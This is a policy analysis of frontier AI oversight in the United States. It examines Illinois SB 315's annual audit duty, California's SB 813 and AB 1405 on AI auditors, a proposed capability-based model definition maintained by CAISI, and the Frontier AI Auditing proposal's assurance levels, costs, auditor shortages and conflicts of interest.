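The Center for Data Innovation would go further than either bill by having CAISI maintain a capability-based definition in consultation with industry. This definition would be closer to the NSA's test, but a civilian agency would maintain it, the public could criticize it, and it could cover dangers other than hacking. CAISI is a natural choice because it already tests unreleased models from several leading developers and can compare them.

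CAISI would need money and a more secure position. The Great American AI Act draft would establish it by statute, authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But the draft would only let CAISI recommend changes to the definition, and the FRONTIER Act gives the job of updating thresholds to the new Under Secretary.

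The proposal could also damage the cooperation that makes CAISI suitable, because companies let it test their models voluntarily. If a high score brought a model under the law, a developer that expected a high score might stop sharing models before release or share a weaker version. CAISI could still test models after release, but that would be too late for duties that should apply beforehand. Congress could prevent this by making access compulsory for models above the compute threshold, but a capability test is most needed for developers whose models fall below it.

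Asking industry for advice is also risky, because the leading companies would gain from a test that covered their competitors but not themselves. CAISI could limit this risk by publishing its reasons for choosing each test and letting outside researchers comment before a new definition takes effect.

Like other capability tests, the definition would work better alongside the compute threshold than in place of it. CAISI could designate a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the model passed a published capability level, and the duties would begin some weeks after CAISI notified the developer. A start-up that had never dealt with the government could use sample tasks to check roughly how close its model was to that level.

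## Independent audits: checking developers against laws and standards

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to have an external auditor, but nobody can enforce that commitment in court. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, which Mondaq (2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. Two California laws on AI auditing, signed in September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited.

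### The audit duty in Illinois

SB 315 applies the audit duty only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests. They must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer, according to the National Law Review (2026). The revenue test uses the previous calendar year. If a developer that already meets the compute test first exceeds $500 million in revenue in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and has until about 1 April to hire an auditor.

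The auditor must judge whether the developer is in "substantial compliance" with the act. The act obliges developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the auditor has to check whether the developer has done so. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. For example, the head of safety might have to sign a form before a model goes on sale.

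Auditors need demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflicts. According to Mondaq, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, as well as a testing company in which the developer had invested. The ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't count, since the developer has to hire the auditor.

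Lawyers' accounts differ on how much of the audit report the public will see. According to the National Law Review, the developer must post a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send both to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Mondaq reports that the developer must publish only a "high-level summary" and give the authorities the report if they ask for it. With only a summary, outsiders would learn the auditor's conclusion but could not judge the evidence for it.

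### What "substantial compliance" can mean

In American law, substantial compliance usually means meeting a rule's essential requirements despite minor lapses. This standard works well enough for a duty such as reporting an incident within 72 hours, but it is harder to apply to a safety framework because the developer decided what the framework would require.

Suppose again that a framework promises two weeks of testing by outside biologists before every release. The developer releases five models in a year; four get the full two weeks and the fifth gets three days. If the fifth model was the most capable, the company broke its promise where it mattered most, yet an auditor who only counted releases would find 80 per cent compliance and might call that substantial. Weighing the lapse by its danger fits the purpose of the law better, but the auditor must then make a judgement that its client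 will dispute.

A competitor that promised only to consider outside testing could do none and still get a better report. Current frameworks have this problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and describe vaguely how well their safeguards work, which gives an auditor little to verify.

An Illinois auditor can still fault a weak framework for leaving out a subject the act requires it to cover, such as protecting the parameters of unreleased models. The auditor could also list the promises that were too vague to test, so that readers would at least know how little they could conclude from a favourable report.

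A favourable report may not protect the developer from a penalty either. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer's failure to follow its framework counts as a violation. The three-day test in the example broke a specific promise. The developer could cite the auditor's finding of substantial compliance in its defence, but a court might decide that the framework required full compliance.

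### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both cover AI in general and don't use California's definition of a frontier model, so they could apply to an audit of a hospital's diagnostic software as well as an audit of GPT-6 Astra.

California's SB 813, as enacted (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as experts in assessing the risks of AI. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing these auditors and procedures for suspending them. It must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

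Verification is voluntary. The law expressly does not require anyone to use one of these organisations or undergo an audit before developing or operating an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

Under AB 1405, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 must first register with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A firm hired in 2029 to check whether a developer is following its SB 53 framework will therefore have to register. "State law" seems to mean California law, but a developer will probably use the same framework in California and Illinois,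 so firms that audit developers under Illinois law may well have to register too.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | large frontier developers | auditors of any AI system or model that seek designation | anyone who audits the controls needed to comply with state law |
| Must developers have an audit? | yes, every year | no | no |
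| How auditors qualify | they must meet the act's tests of expertise and independence | the agency designates them | they register with the agency |
| Main date | audits from January 2028 | criteria due by January 2028 | registration compulsory from January 2029 |

To register under AB 1405, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, its certifications and a description of the standards it uses. Registration is not a sign of quality, and the agency must publish a statement that it does not endorse the auditor. The rules for the audit itself are stricter. The auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held an important role at the client related to the audit's subject. People conducting the audit may not negotiate for a job with the client while working on it.

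Under AB 1405, the auditor's report has to include the audit's results, any deficiencies, whether the client followed its internal safety standards, and anything within the scope of the audit that the auditor could not assess. If a developer withheld its test logs, for instance, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it.

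### Whether passing an audit protects a developer

Under SB 813, an audit gives a developer little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took care, but the court can still find the developer negligent. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives companies much more protection, because reasonable conformity with a recognised framework is a defence.

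The wording does not distinguish between good and bad results, so an injured person might use an audit against the developer, particularly if the auditor had warned about the flaw that caused the harm. This makes the scheme fairer to injured people but less attractive to developers. A developer that suspected a serious weakness might prefer not to invite an auditor, but in Illinois it would have to.

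### The frontier AI auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best "on a broad suite of general capability benchmarks". It mainly concerns closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Several of its more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if audits became compulsory.

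The proposal recommends auditing the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's risks. For example, a developer might protect its public chatbot well while its researchers use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. An accurate finding about the chatbot can also become outdated within days if the developer gives the chatbot a new tool or loosens a filter.

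Audits also vary in how much they can detect. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | usually weeks | several versions of one system, some internal documents | gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | months | key systems in more depth, decision records, staff in several departments | problems in areas it did not sample |
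| 3 | years | any system, process or decision | highly sophisticated deception |
| 4 | continuous | everything, including unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at level 1 mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At level 2, it repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least level 1 for all frontier AI, and level 2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. They suggest that these might be companies that, in the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best one. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote.

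They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation is about the cost of a level 2 audit. A developer might therefore lose no money by skipping its first audit, but the higher penalty for later violations would make this a poor long-term strategy.

### A developer close to the threshold

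Brundage and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold does not significantly change how auditing should work. They think being able to change the threshold as AI develops matters more. They give the example of pre-training compute, which early rules relied on but which now accounts for less of a model's ability. Their argument is sound for the design of audits, because an auditor's methods and need for independence would be much the same whatever the measure.

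The definition is less satisfactory for a developer that needs to know whether it must have an audit. Suppose its model scores 72 on a set of benchmarks and the best model of a year ago scored 70, which puts the developer's model within the one-year limit. Three months later, the best model of a year ago is one that scored 74, and the developer's model is outside the limit. A level 2 audit takes months, so the developer could leave the category before the auditor had finished. Someone would also have to choose the benchmarks, and on a different set the model might never have qualified.

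A change in the pace of progress would also move the threshold. If the best score rises from 60 to 80 in a year, the definition covers every model that scores at least 60, but if it rises only from 79 to 80, the threshold is 79. A slowdown could therefore exempt a model that scored 75, even though the model had become no safer.

The power to change the threshold would help future developers more than this one, which has to decide now whether to hire an auditor. A law could address this by determining each developer's status once a year and keeping it fixed until the audit is complete. Illinois's revenue test already works roughly like this, because a company knows its revenue for the previous year.

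Being just above the Illinois revenue threshold also has modest consequences. A developer with revenue of $510 million would spend about 0.12 per cent of it on an audit costing $600,000, plus staff time. Under a capability test with no revenue minimum, a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 12 per cent on the same audit, although it would probably have raised far more than that from investors.

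The threshold matters more to people a model might harm, because a developer just below it may have a model as dangerous as one just above it, but no audit. Requiring a level 1 audit somewhat below the threshold and a level 2 audit above it would make the threshold's exact position matter less. Brundage and colleagues define these levels but do not settle which developers need which level.

### Why use outside auditors and shared standards

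Published frameworks and reports leave out much of what an outsider would need to know. A developer has good reason not to publish how it tests for help with biological weapons, or how it protects its models from theft. An auditor can examine this material in confidence and publish a conclusion. Some evidence suggests that outside testing improves safety. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems before release and that the developers then fixed them.

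An auditor that works for several developers can also compare them, and this is much easier if it holds them all to the same standard. If auditors check each developer only against its own framework, two developers may both receive favourable reports but differ greatly in safety. A shared standard can help even if it isn't binding on everyone. For example, it could specify how long outside biologists should test a model and what access they need, and the auditor could report where a developer had done less.

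### Too few qualified auditors

The main practical objection is that few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

If ten developers each needed ten auditors for six months, the audits would take 50 person-years. That is most of a year's work for METR and Apollo combined, even at the upper estimates, and would leave them little time for research or for testing new models. Illinois's start date gives other firms about a year from the end of 2026 to train auditors, but those firms may hire from METR and Apollo.

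Large accounting firms could supply more staff and already know how to examine internal controls. AB 1405 makes it easier for them to do these audits by letting licensed accountants follow their profession's rules on independence and competence instead of the law's own list. Those rules require competence, but an accountant who can tell whether a manager approved a release may not be able to tell whether the biological tests behind it were sound. An accounting firm would need to bring in specialists to judge the tests, and those specialists are scarce.

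### Auditors paid by their clients

The second objection concerns who pays the auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as one of the failures that can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

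Andersen as a whole did not depend heavily on Enron, since it was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had many other clients. This makes the precedent more worrying for AI. A small firm that audits only frontier developers would have few possible clients, and losing one could put it out of business. It would also need the developer's cooperation to see unreleased models, so it could lose access as well as income if it wrote a critical report.

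Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a public board to inspect auditors. Conflicts of interest have continued, but Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. AB 1405 is a weaker version that lets the agency investigate auditors who are reported and remove them from the register, but does not set up routine inspections.

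Both California laws allow the audited developer to pay its auditor. SB 813 only forbids a designated organisation to accept a fee that depends on the result. This prevents the most direct financial pressure, but a developer unhappy with the result can still hire a different auditor the next year. Instead, a regulator could collect a levy from all large developers and assign the auditors itself. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues discuss both ideas but do not choose between them, because there is little evidence on how well either works. For level 3 audits, however, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

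### Standards that nobody can fail

Better auditors would not make up for vague standards. According to Mondaq, Illinois requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditing standards cover matters such as how to gather evidence and report a conclusion, but not how much help with a biological weapon is too much or how long a safety test should last. An auditor can follow them perfectly and still have only the developer's own promises to check. ISO/IEC 42001 certification would not fill this gap, because the standard concerns how a company manages AI.

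AB 1405 requires auditors to use widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Many of the most important tests for frontier models do not have such standards yet. SB 813's working groups could identify some, and the Government Operations Agency must regularly review its published criteria. If those criteria included minimum testing times or required access to a version of the model without safeguards, auditors could report a clear failure when a developer did not meet them. SB 813 is voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could choose not to be verified, unless a law like Illinois's required its auditor to use the same criteria.
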